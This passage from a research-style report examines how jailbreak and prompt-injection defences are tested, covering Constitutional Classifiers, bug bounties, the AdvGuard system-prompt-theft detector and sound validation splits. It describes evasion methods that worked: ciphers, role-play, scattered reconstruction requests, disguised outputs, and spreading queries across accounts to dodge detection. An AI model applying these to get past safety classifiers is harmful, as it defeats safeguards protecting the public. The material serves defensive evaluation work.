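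How much effectiveness a defence lost against altered jailbreaks depended on how it used the generated ones. In one alternative to the fine-tuned filter, a language model wrote a regular expression (a pattern of characters) for each observed or generated jailbreak. The pattern had to match the jailbreak but none of a set of benign prompts, and the system blocked any prompt that matched a pattern. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more effectiveness than the fine-tuned filter when the strategies changed. For example, a pattern written for strings of ASCII codes would not match a string of dots and dashes. The fine-tuned filter started from a model that could already recognise many harmful prompts, which probably helped it with unfamiliar wording.

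A simple classifier based on prompt embeddings also lost more performance than the fine-tuned filter. All of these defences learned from the same imitations, so the size of the gap depends on the defence as well as the generator.

### Training on plain requests alone

Protection can also extend to whole attack families that were absent from training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that scales selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its only harmful training examples were plain requests. The rate was 98.3% with human-written jailbreaks alone, 97.2% with GCG attacks alone, and 96.6% with all three types together.

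This result is much better than those from the leave-one-dataset-out tests of prompt detectors. One possible reason is that the defence adjusts a language model that may already have learned to refuse harmful requests, so the model has less to learn from the attacks. The averages could still hide a family of attacks that often succeeds. The defended model also wrongly refused between 10% and 11% of prompts in a test of over-refusal, whichever attacks it was trained on.

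### Classifiers trained from a list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from rules instead of observed attacks. Their "constitution" is a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone buy or purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests for each item on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates or paraphrases these texts, applies known jailbreak techniques to them, or combines several of these changes.

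The researchers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both are fine-tuned language models.

For an automated test, Sharma and colleagues wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them using published jailbreaks, their own attacks on earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers and translations. They kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Because some of the disguises overlapped with those in the training data, they also set aside 5,681 attempts that used only disguises absent from training. These included entirely new jailbreaks and others designed to get past classifiers.

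Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the jailbreak attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The blocking result is stronger evidence than a same-generator split could give, because whole transformations were missing from the training data.

It is less clear how many of the attempts behind the 95% were held out. Sharma and colleagues call them held-out attempts and report a held-out subset of 5,681. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test of 10,000 generated prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded. If the 10,000 include the 5,681, more than 40% of the test used disguises that may have been in the training data. Even if all 440 successes came from the held-out attempts, the classifiers would have blocked about 92% of those 5,681, still far above 14%.

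The held-out disguises were also new mainly to the classifier that checks prompts. The answer classifier reads only the model's answer, and a new disguise in the prompt can lead to an answer much like those in the training data. This classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the new disguises made the model give poorer answers, which looked more suspicious.

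Scoring complete answers can also hide a classifier's delay in stopping harmful ones. In a check on 10,000 answers, the system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases the user would have seen harmful text before the classifier stopped the answer.

### Did the thresholds fit the test?

Sharma and colleagues needed a threshold for each of their two classifiers. They tried different pairs and kept the one that caught the most attacks in their "jailbreaking dataset" while staying under fixed limits on false positives, measured on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless prompts. They do not say whether they excluded the 5,681 held-out attempts when they chose the thresholds. If they included them, the thresholds depended on the test data even though the classifiers' training did not, a pitfall that Arp and colleagues list.

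The choice of thresholds probably has little effect on the average score, because two numbers cannot be fitted closely to thousands of examples. If the researchers tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds, Hoeffding's inequality can allow for this by dividing δ, the accepted probability of error, by 10,000. With 5,681 independent attempts and 95% confidence, the margin is then 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a single pair fixed in advance. The real margin is wider, because the attempts apply a limited set of disguises to the same ten questions and so are not independent. Even so, the choice of thresholds can't explain most of a rise from 14% to 95%.

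The overlap matters more for attacks with new disguises. Some disguises are easier to catch in the prompt and others in the answer, so the best pair of thresholds depends on which disguises are in the data. If the held-out attempts influenced the choice of thresholds, the defence had an advantage in the test that it would not have against a disguise nobody had collected. A separate validation set with other disguises would avoid this.

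### A bug bounty on a stricter prototype

Before building the system in the automated test, Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack an earlier prototype. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its larger classifiers were set so strictly that it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject. They had ten target questions and could earn up to $15,000.

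About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained answers that met this standard for more than six questions. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

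The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that by chance contained enough of the expected terms. Another apparent success came from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test that runs only the classifiers on stored text would not detect such a fault.

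The result is good evidence about the prototype, but much weaker evidence about a system that refuses far fewer prompts. Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts. These succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% of the time when the prototype's classifiers guarded it. They succeeded even less often against an improved version that refused only about 1.74% of traffic. But the bounty participants had not been trying to break the improved version, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the replay may therefore not be representative.

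### Seven days in public

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. The demo was more like the system in the automated test than the prototype was, though Anthropic does not say the classifiers were identical. It had eight levels, and participants had to get a detailed answer to one question at each level.

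Over seven days, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, which Anthropic estimates took 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The other two got answers to all eight questions with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

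The winners succeeded with well-known kinds of attack. Anthropic lists ciphers and encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection among the most successful strategies. The method Sharma and colleagues published even trains the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code. But the winners could search for a version that worked against these particular classifiers, while the automated test used a fixed list of prompts.

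Finding jailbreaks was easier in the demo than it would be in practice, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal operation, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain on the jailbreaks those users found. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining their classifiers with the rapid response that Peng and colleagues tested, but the demo does not show how well that would work.

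The static success rate of 4.4% is the share of a prepared list of attacks that gets through, while the number of winners, four among 339 participants, depends on how long people try and what they learn from each failure. The number of winners matters more for a universal jailbreak, because one person can find it and many others can copy it.

Later summaries can mix up the two human tests. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That matches the outcome of the demo, since participants in the bounty on the prototype found no universal jailbreak.

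The contrast between static and adaptive tests also appears in defences other than Anthropic's classifiers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of them, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

### What attackers found in the next round

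*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-classifier design further and found it vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as computer code, and asks the model to put them together. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings".

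Training on more generated examples would not fix the second weakness. A text about food flavourings can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user and the model agreed the words would mean, and a classifier given only the answer lacks the information to tell which. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

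These disguises have a drawback for the attacker, because the model also reasons less well. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

They then paid people to attack four systems. The first was their own implementation of the older two-classifier design, which was neither the bounty prototype nor the demo system. The second used one exchange classifier. The third had two stages, with an exchange classifier that needed little compute deciding which conversations a better one should check. The fourth, the production system, used a linear probe on the model's activations for the first check. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers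 to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
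| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were as easy to break as the older design, a split at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence that the production system is the strongest of the four is weaker. Even in a comparison with the older design alone, if the two were equally easy to break, the production system would have at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but participants learned from earlier ones.

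The tests also differed in other ways. For the last two systems, participants received practice questions with the grading criteria, the rewards for universal jailbreaks were larger, and four of the eight questions were new. The systems guarded three different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

For quick comparisons between designs, the researchers used about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, none of whose exchanges had been used to train the classifiers. This is stricter than a random split, which would put different attempts by the same person in both training and test. Two people can still use the same strategy, so the split does not guarantee new attack families. The exchanges are also fixed, and the people who wrote them were not adapting to the designs being compared.

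In this test, Cunningham and colleagues set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The thresholds therefore depend only on benign data, which avoids the possible overlap in the 2025 study. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that minimised attack success on the test set. This probably made little difference for their best combination, a probe with a small classifier, since equal weights did almost as well. They warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend that people also attack the system regularly.

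The version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, calls the two-stage system production-grade and reports that bounty participants made more than 560,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty result therefore depends partly on who took part and what tools they used.

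## When can a same-generator split be trusted?

A same-generator split gives a trustworthy score if the attacks that reach the deployed defence come from the same generator. The score can also be trusted if the defence relies on a feature that every attack must have, because new attacks will then have it too. Developers can check where their attacks come from, but a high score on the split is not evidence that the defence relies on such a feature.

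### When the attacks do come from the generator

Suppose a team runs a regression test to check whether its updated jailbreak filter still blocks five published templates. A same-generator split measures this directly, because the team needs to test the filter on new requests in the same five templates.

PIGuard, the prompt injection detector trained partly on BIPIA inputs, is a real example. BIPIA splits its attack texts into a training half and a test half. Liu found that, at a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections when the test used both halves and 95.1% when it used only the test half. For an operator whose documents and attacks resemble those in BIPIA, 95.1% is a reasonable estimate, though probably a little high, because PIGuard's training data also contain 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. The estimate does not apply to AgentDojo, where PIGuard missed nearly all injections.

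### When every attack shares what the defence looks for

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows why a shared feature matters. A classifier predicts a label from a shape and a colour. The shape has the same relationship to the label in both datasets, but the colour matches the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the shifted test data. At p = 0.98, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from nearly 99% in training to 14% after the shift. A classifier that used only the shape stayed near 85% in both.

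A same-generator split would have given a trustworthy score for the shape classifier. But it would also have scored the other classifier 14 points higher, and the developer could not have told from the two scores which one to trust. Developers therefore need other evidence that a defence uses a shared feature, such as a design that keeps other features out of its input.

Harmful output is an obvious candidate for a shared feature, because someone who wants instructions for making a weapon has to get them from the model, whatever the prompt looks like. This may be why Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier did well on disguises absent from its training data. But the defence also has to be able to detect the shared feature, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't do so when the answer is encoded.

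Other features are common in attacks but not necessary to them. Many suffix attacks contain strings of characters that a language model finds very improbable, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity. Tehabsim and colleagues found that such a filter helped against several suffix attacks but did less well against attacks in fluent language. Testing the filter on a same-generator split of suffix attacks would make it look much more general than it is.

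### A detector of system-prompt theft

A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a developer gives a language model, and attackers try to make the model reveal it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called AdvGuard that got a nearly perfect score on attack families that were not in its training data.

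AdvGuard first checks each query on its own with a small language model. It then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough. A user who keeps rewording one request therefore builds up a cluster of linked queries. Once a cluster has 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high, and a neural network classifies the pattern of links. The network receives the strength and arrangement of the links but not the words of the queries, so it can't memorise a template's text.

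Nayan and colleagues left out each of four attack families in turn, training on the other three. Each test had about 2,000 clusters, half of them attacks. The detection rate was 99.90% for one family and 100% for the other three, with no false positives. The mean of 99.98% corresponds to about one miss in 4,000 attack clusters.

For a claim about new families, however, the sample size is four. By the zero-failure bound explained earlier, a detector that misses none of four families could still miss up to 53% of all families, at 95% confidence. Even this bound holds only if the four families are independent draws from future attacks.

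The four families generate queries differently: one paraphrases requests, one optimises queries against a substitute model, one trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, and one makes random changes to existing prompts. But in this test all four send many similar queries, which is what AdvGuard checks for. For this detector they are therefore close to a single family, and with one family the bound rises to 95%.

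Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that a direct attempt at theft may succeed in one turn and that the queries in a longer attack need not resemble each other. Their test also made some attacks more repetitive than necessary. For attacks that search on a substitute model, they sent every candidate query to the defended system, but a real attacker could search privately and send only the best few.

They also exclude attackers who use several accounts. Someone could send 29 similar queries from each of ten accounts without any cluster reaching 30. Only the check on single queries would then apply. That check alone caught 69% of attacks mixed into ordinary conversations, although it caught at least 95% in tests with other collections of prompts.

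The 99.98% also seems to describe only the network that classifies clusters, not the whole system. On mixed traffic, the full system caught between 91% and 100% of attack queries and flagged up to 3.4% of benign ones. In one test that mixed all four attack families with WildChat conversations, about a quarter of the alarms were false, judging by the published scores. Benign users also send many similar queries when they polish a text with a chatbot.

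When two of the attacks could react to AdvGuard's refusals, exact recovery of the system prompt fell from between 73% and 95% without a defence to at most 1% with AdvGuard. These attacks were not designed to evade AdvGuard, so the result is evidence that it protects against repetitive theft attempts from a single account, but not against theft in general.

### Does the better score still belong to the better defence?

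Inflated scores could still be useful for choosing between defences if they are all inflated in a regular way. The best evidence for this comes from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on held-out images from the training distribution with their accuracy on images from elsewhere. For many pairs of data sets, the models lay almost exactly on a line when the two accuracies were plotted against each other. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, the line explained 99.5% of the variation.

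The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into a position on the normal curve. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, Miller and colleagues derive the relationship in a simple model with two classes of normally distributed points:

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy before the shift).

The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and moves the classes in a random direction. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy before the shift has about 87.5% after it, and a model with 99% has about 94.8%. Both pre-shift scores were too high, but they ranked the models correctly.

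The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the model. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, as an adaptive attacker does.

They also found exceptions without any adversary. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose shifted test data comes from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from 50% to 95% accuracy on the new one. Similarity among the examples may contribute to this variation. Accuracy after the shift became much less predictable when the researchers built test sets from many altered copies of a few images, a structure that sets of generated attack variants share.

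Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. They retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks many times, partly with a method that makes each copy rely on different features. Up to a point, accuracy rose on both the familiar hospitals and the new one. Beyond that point, it kept rising on the familiar hospitals but fell on the new one. They saw inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets.

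They attribute this to the effect seen in the colour and shape simulation, where relying more on a shortcut raises one score and lowers the other. Earlier studies could miss the inverse pattern because they compared too narrow a range of models. It disappeared from Teney and colleagues' own data when they kept only ordinary models trained for the same length of time and pooled all ten networks. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relationship. Malware labels based on conflicting antivirus verdicts contain such errors.

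### Rankings of attack detectors

For attack detectors, the recent evidence is mostly against relying on the ranking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares nine filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first on the public prompts with 91.0% accuracy but got only 33.8% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-1B fell from 60.9% to 51.0% but ranked first on the new prompts. Of the 36 pairs of filters, 19 kept their order and 17 swapped, about what shuffling the list would produce.

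The ranking on the new prompts is also unreliable. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 should be blocked, so a filter that flagged everything would be 93% accurate. The two filters that did best on them handled only about 65% of benign prompts correctly in the full test, compared with at least 88% for the other seven, so they may have ranked highest partly because they flag more prompts of all kinds. Young still recommends Qwen3Guard against known attack patterns, where a score on familiar attacks is the relevant measure.

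Liu measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. When fifteen injection detectors were ranked by detection rate, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench (an agent benchmark unrelated to the statistic), and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Rankings by false positive rate were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. A team can therefore learn more from one benchmark about which detectors will raise false alarms than about which will catch attacks.

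The low agreement between AgentDojo and τ-bench also shows that replacing a same-generator split with one unfamiliar test set isn't enough to rank detectors reliably. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the best detector depended on the type of attack and on how many false positives the operator accepts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports the same problem for language models fine-tuned on other tasks. After controlling for performance on familiar data, it found that results on two unfamiliar test sets could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the model and the pair of sets.

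Rankings sometimes hold. In the malware tests by Patel and colleagues, XGBoost came first on the ordinary split and at all three levels of difficulty. But two other detectors switched order in the same tests, and a similar reversal occurred for Android malware when researchers removed near-duplicates. A developer who has only same-generator scores can't tell whether a ranking will hold.

### Tests that are too hard or off target

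A family-disjoint score can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The simplest reason is that most attacks in deployment may come from old families. The detector in the earlier example missed 40% of attacks from new families, which is the rate a family-disjoint test would measure, but only 4.9% of all attacks in deployment.

The withheld attacks may also be ones that the defence was never meant to stop. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardNet* that ProtectAI-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 generated prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors. They interpret this as memorisation and a complete failure to generalise. But ProtectAI-v2 detects prompt injection, and the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests with no injected instructions. A score of zero there is poor evidence of how the detector would handle new injections, though it does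 matter to an operator who expected the detector to stop harmful requests as well.

*GuardNet* presents a competing detector, which had an F1 of 0.714 on the same prompts. That is only slightly better than the 0.667 from flagging all 200, and the detector wrongly flagged 53% of the benign prompts.

Attacks written for a test can be unrepresentatively hard too. Young acknowledges that the new prompts, which were written for the study, may favour styles expected to succeed. One hard prompt is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a person planning staff training might ask. A filter that lets it through has arguably made the right decision, even if the test counts it as a miss.

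The language model may still refuse a harmful prompt that goes undetected, so a missed prompt does not necessarily lead to harm. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore treats whether a score recognises harmful prompts and whether it predicts which jailbreaks succeed as separate questions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses two criteria for its held-out benchmarks that would avoid some of these problems. The benchmark must test the same failure mechanism as the development data, and it must come from a different domain or use new scenarios. JBB-Behaviors fails the first criterion as a test of an injection detector, while a same-generator split fails the second. However, the first criterion can be too lenient if attackers can switch to another mechanism.

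### Claims that each split can support

The table assumes correct labels and a representative set of benign inputs. None of the splits supports a claim about an adaptive attacker.

| Split | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same-generator | The defence catches this share of further variants from this generator. | Performance on other generators and new families, and often which defence is better there |
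| Time-ordered | A defence trained up to this date caught this share of the attacks collected in the following period. | Performance in other periods, and how much of any loss comes from new families |
| Family-disjoint | The defence caught this share of attacks from these families without training on them. | Performance on families unlike these, and the overall detection rate in deployment |

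## How should a defence be tested against new attack families?

A team that wants to know how its defence handles new attack families has to keep some families out of all its earlier work, including the choice of model and threshold. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the claim that the test should support.
2. Record the generator, family, source and date of every example.
3. Remove near-duplicates.
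4. Assign whole families to training, tuning or testing, and only then generate variants.
5. Choose the model and its threshold on tuning data that is separate from both the training and the test data.
6. Test on attacks that are newer than the training data.
7. Keep some families sealed until the end, preferably ones that other people made.
8. Let people or adaptive attack programs try to defeat the finished defence.

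### The claim decides the split

Medical researchers often have many recordings from each of a few patients, much as a security team has many variants of a few attack families. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to recognise six activities, such as standing and climbing stairs, from the phone sensors of up to 30 people. When recordings from the same person could be in both the training and test data, the error rate was about 2%, even with only two people. When the classifier was tested on people who were not in the training data, the error rate was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30.

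Either split can be right, depending on how the system will be used. An app that learns its owner's habits will receive new recordings from the same person, while a diagnostic tool will receive recordings from new patients. Saeb and colleagues therefore argue that test data should differ from training data in the same way that real-world data will.

For a jailbreak filter, the claim might be that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it catches at least 80% of attacks from families that first appeared after its training. Unlike a regression test on known templates, a test of this claim must include new families. Writing the claim down before testing also stops the team from choosing whichever claim the results support.

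A split can be too strict. Ecologists often hold out whole regions, because nearby places resemble each other. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, found that such splits were almost always more appropriate than random ones for predicting new data. But they warn that holding out a region can remove a range of conditions, such as all the coldest sites, from the training data. The test then overstates the error of a model that will only make predictions for familiar conditions. Similarly, withholding every non-English attack would make a filter look weaker than it will be if its developers intend to train it on such attacks before release.

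The gap can also be small. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* reports an accuracy of 66.2% with one clinical site left out at a time and 67.8% with ordinary cross-validation. A team has to run both tests to measure its own gap.

### Where each example came from

Two data sets with different names can contain the same attacks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) analyses prompts from one public jailbreak collection and tests its defence on 200 prompts from another, half of them jailbreaks. It calls the test data distinct from the training data, but also says that the first collection took its jailbreaks from the second. The test attacks therefore share a source with the training attacks, and some could be identical. Teams should record where each prompt first appeared, as well as where they downloaded it, to catch such overlaps.

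Benign examples need the same records. Arp and colleagues trained a Drebin-style detector on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play too, it caught 84.6%. The address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which market an app came from.

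The family is the hardest entry to fill in. Maple, Yucel and colleagues, whose jailbreak benchmark appears below, assign each attack to a single category by its main mechanism. Written rules like this make the labels repeatable, but an attack that combines role-play with a cipher still shares features with two categories. When the boundary between two groups is disputed, it is safer to keep both on the same side of the split and count them as one family in the statistics, as Fomin did with the two password-extraction data sets.

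Ecologists can measure where to draw such a line. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) estimates how far apart two places must be before their data stop resembling each other, and makes its test regions that large. A security team can similarly compare the text or code of two attack families to decide whether to merge them. It should not merge them just because a detector trained on one also catches the other, since that would remove the cases where the detector generalises well and leave only hard families in the test.

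### Clean, split, then generate

The team should remove near-duplicates before the split, or copies of one attack can end up in both the training and test sets. It should also assign each family to one of those sets before generating variants, because a language model that has seen examples from all families may borrow wording from one when it paraphrases another. The harmful requests need to be split too, or the same request will appear in a training template and a test template.

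It also helps to use a different generator for the test attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested three versions of one persuasion technique, each generated by a different model. On Llama-2, the detector MTK caught 74% of the prompts generated by GPT-3.5, 68% of those by GPT-4 and 24% of those by Llama-2. These sets have only 19, 44 and 37 prompts, but the difference between the last two is unlikely to be due to chance. A team that tested only the GPT-4 version would have overestimated how well MTK detects the technique.

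The test data should then stay unused until the final evaluation. Arp and colleagues found that at least 73% of the 30 security papers they reviewed let information from outside the training data influence the model. A common mistake was to calculate word weights over the whole data set before splitting it. They also advise against removing examples with uncertain labels from the test set, because a deployed detector will have to classify such inputs.

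### How the choice of tuning data changes the result

The data a team uses to choose between candidate models or settings can change the final score by many points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured this effect with image classifiers. Each of their seven data sets has several "domains", such as photos, sketches and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out.

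For each method, they tried 20 combinations of settings, then picked the best in three ways. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent. ERM is ordinary training, which minimises the average error. IRM looks for features that have the same link to the label in every domain. Colored MNIST is a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

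| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all seven data sets | IRM, all seven data sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Spare images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, choosing the settings on the test domain raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2% and made it look far better than ordinary training. With settings chosen on the training domains, the two methods performed equally well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. They accept results tuned on the test domain only if researchers label them as such and limit access to the test data.

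The middle row has the lowest averages, which is a reason not to expect too much from tuning on unfamiliar groups. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. Without that data set, ordinary training averages 69.5% with the first way of choosing and 68.7% with the second. Leaving out a domain also means the candidates learn from fewer domains than the final model will.

For attack detectors, tuning on separate attack families is still the better default. If every candidate has memorised the training templates, they will all score nearly perfectly on spare variants, and those scores won't help the team choose between them. Whichever way the team tunes, the final score is valid as long as the test families played no part in the choice.

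Fomin's results show why it can be tempting to choose a probe's settings using the test data. A probe that read the model's activations at the end of the user's message was 43% accurate on the HarmBench data set and 71% accurate on LLMail. A probe that read them just before the model's answer was 65% accurate on HarmBench and 29% accurate on LLMail. A researcher who picked the better position for each data set would report 65% and 71%, although neither probe achieves both. Fomin used one position and one layer throughout, even though another layer was slightly more accurate overall (82.3% compared with 81.8%).

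In the AdvGuard experiment, Nayan and colleagues kept each test family out of both training and tuning, which is enough for a valid test. But they took the tuning attacks from the same families as the training attacks, so they could not tune the defence for performance on unfamiliar families.

### Nested leave-one-family-out testing

When a team has few families, dividing them into three fixed groups leaves very few for each purpose. In nested leave-one-family-out testing, every family serves as the test family once. The team first divides its benign data into separate parts for training, setting thresholds and testing, then proceeds as follows:

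1. Set aside one family, with all its variants, as the test family.
2. Set aside a second family for tuning. Train every candidate on the other families, set its threshold to the chosen false positive rate, and measure how much of the tuning family it catches.
3. Repeat step 2 with each of the remaining families as the tuning family, and pick the candidate with the best average.
4. Train that candidate on all families except the test family, set its threshold again, and score it once on the test family.
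5. Start again with a different test family, until each has had its turn.

The main drawback is the amount of training. The general formula in Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, gives the number of training runs for F families and C candidates as

F × ((F − 1) × C + 1).

Eight families and five candidates require 8 × (7 × 5 + 1) = 288 training runs. If the benign data and random starting values stay fixed, a detector trained without families A and B is the same whichever of them is the test family, so a team can train it once and reuse it. There are 28 pairs of families, so 28 × 5 + 8 = 148 runs are enough.

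The team can save more by leaving out several families at a time in step 2. *Machine learning models for Si nanoparticle growth in nonthermal plasma* (2025) did this by dividing the many kinds of particle that can strike a growing silicon particle into five groups for tuning. In its preliminary tests, tuning on unfamiliar groups improved predictions for other unfamiliar groups, unlike in the image experiments.

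The 148 runs are quick for a linear probe, since the team computes the activations only once, but they may take too much compute for a large fine-tuned model. Fixing all settings in advance reduces the eight-family test to eight runs, and Baygin and colleagues note that nesting adds little when there is nothing left to choose.

The eight scores measure the whole procedure, because a different candidate may win in each round. To get a detector for release, the team repeats the tuning on all eight families, then trains the winner on all of them. This last run produces no new estimate of performance, so the eight scores remain the best available.

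### Newer attacks and pretrained models

Nested testing ignores dates, so it can test a detector on an old family after training it on that family's descendants, which is easier than the reverse. The final test should therefore use attacks that are newer than all the training and tuning data, with benign inputs from the same months, as the TESSERACT constraints require. If the deployed detector will retrain itself regularly, the tested one should retrain on the same schedule.

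Dates also matter when a detector is a fine-tuned language model, because its pretraining data may already include forum posts and research papers about a jailbreak. Searching that data could reveal this, but many providers do not publish it, and a search for exact prompts would miss descriptions of the method.

A simpler check is to compare the date an attack family first appeared with the model's release date. Fixed weights cannot contain information from after their release, so a family that first appeared later is new to the model. This check does not work for a hosted model that the provider updates under the same name. Even with fixed weights, a family that seems new may be a renamed version of an earlier idea.

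Prior exposure to old public attacks is not a flaw in the detector, because a deployed version with the same pretraining will catch those attacks just as well. But its score on them is weak evidence about unpublished attacks, so the team should separately report its scores on attack families from before and after the release date. A lower score on the later families would suggest exposure, although those attacks might just be harder.

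Arp and colleagues see a similar problem with well-known data sets. Researchers know so much about these data sets that new methods can benefit from the test data even if nobody trains on it. Arp and colleagues recommend also testing on more recent data.

### Sealed families and live attackers

Baygin and colleagues describe a "lockbox", a test set that developers open once, after they have finalised the model and threshold. If they then change the model because of the result, the lockbox becomes development data, and they need a new one to support their next claim.

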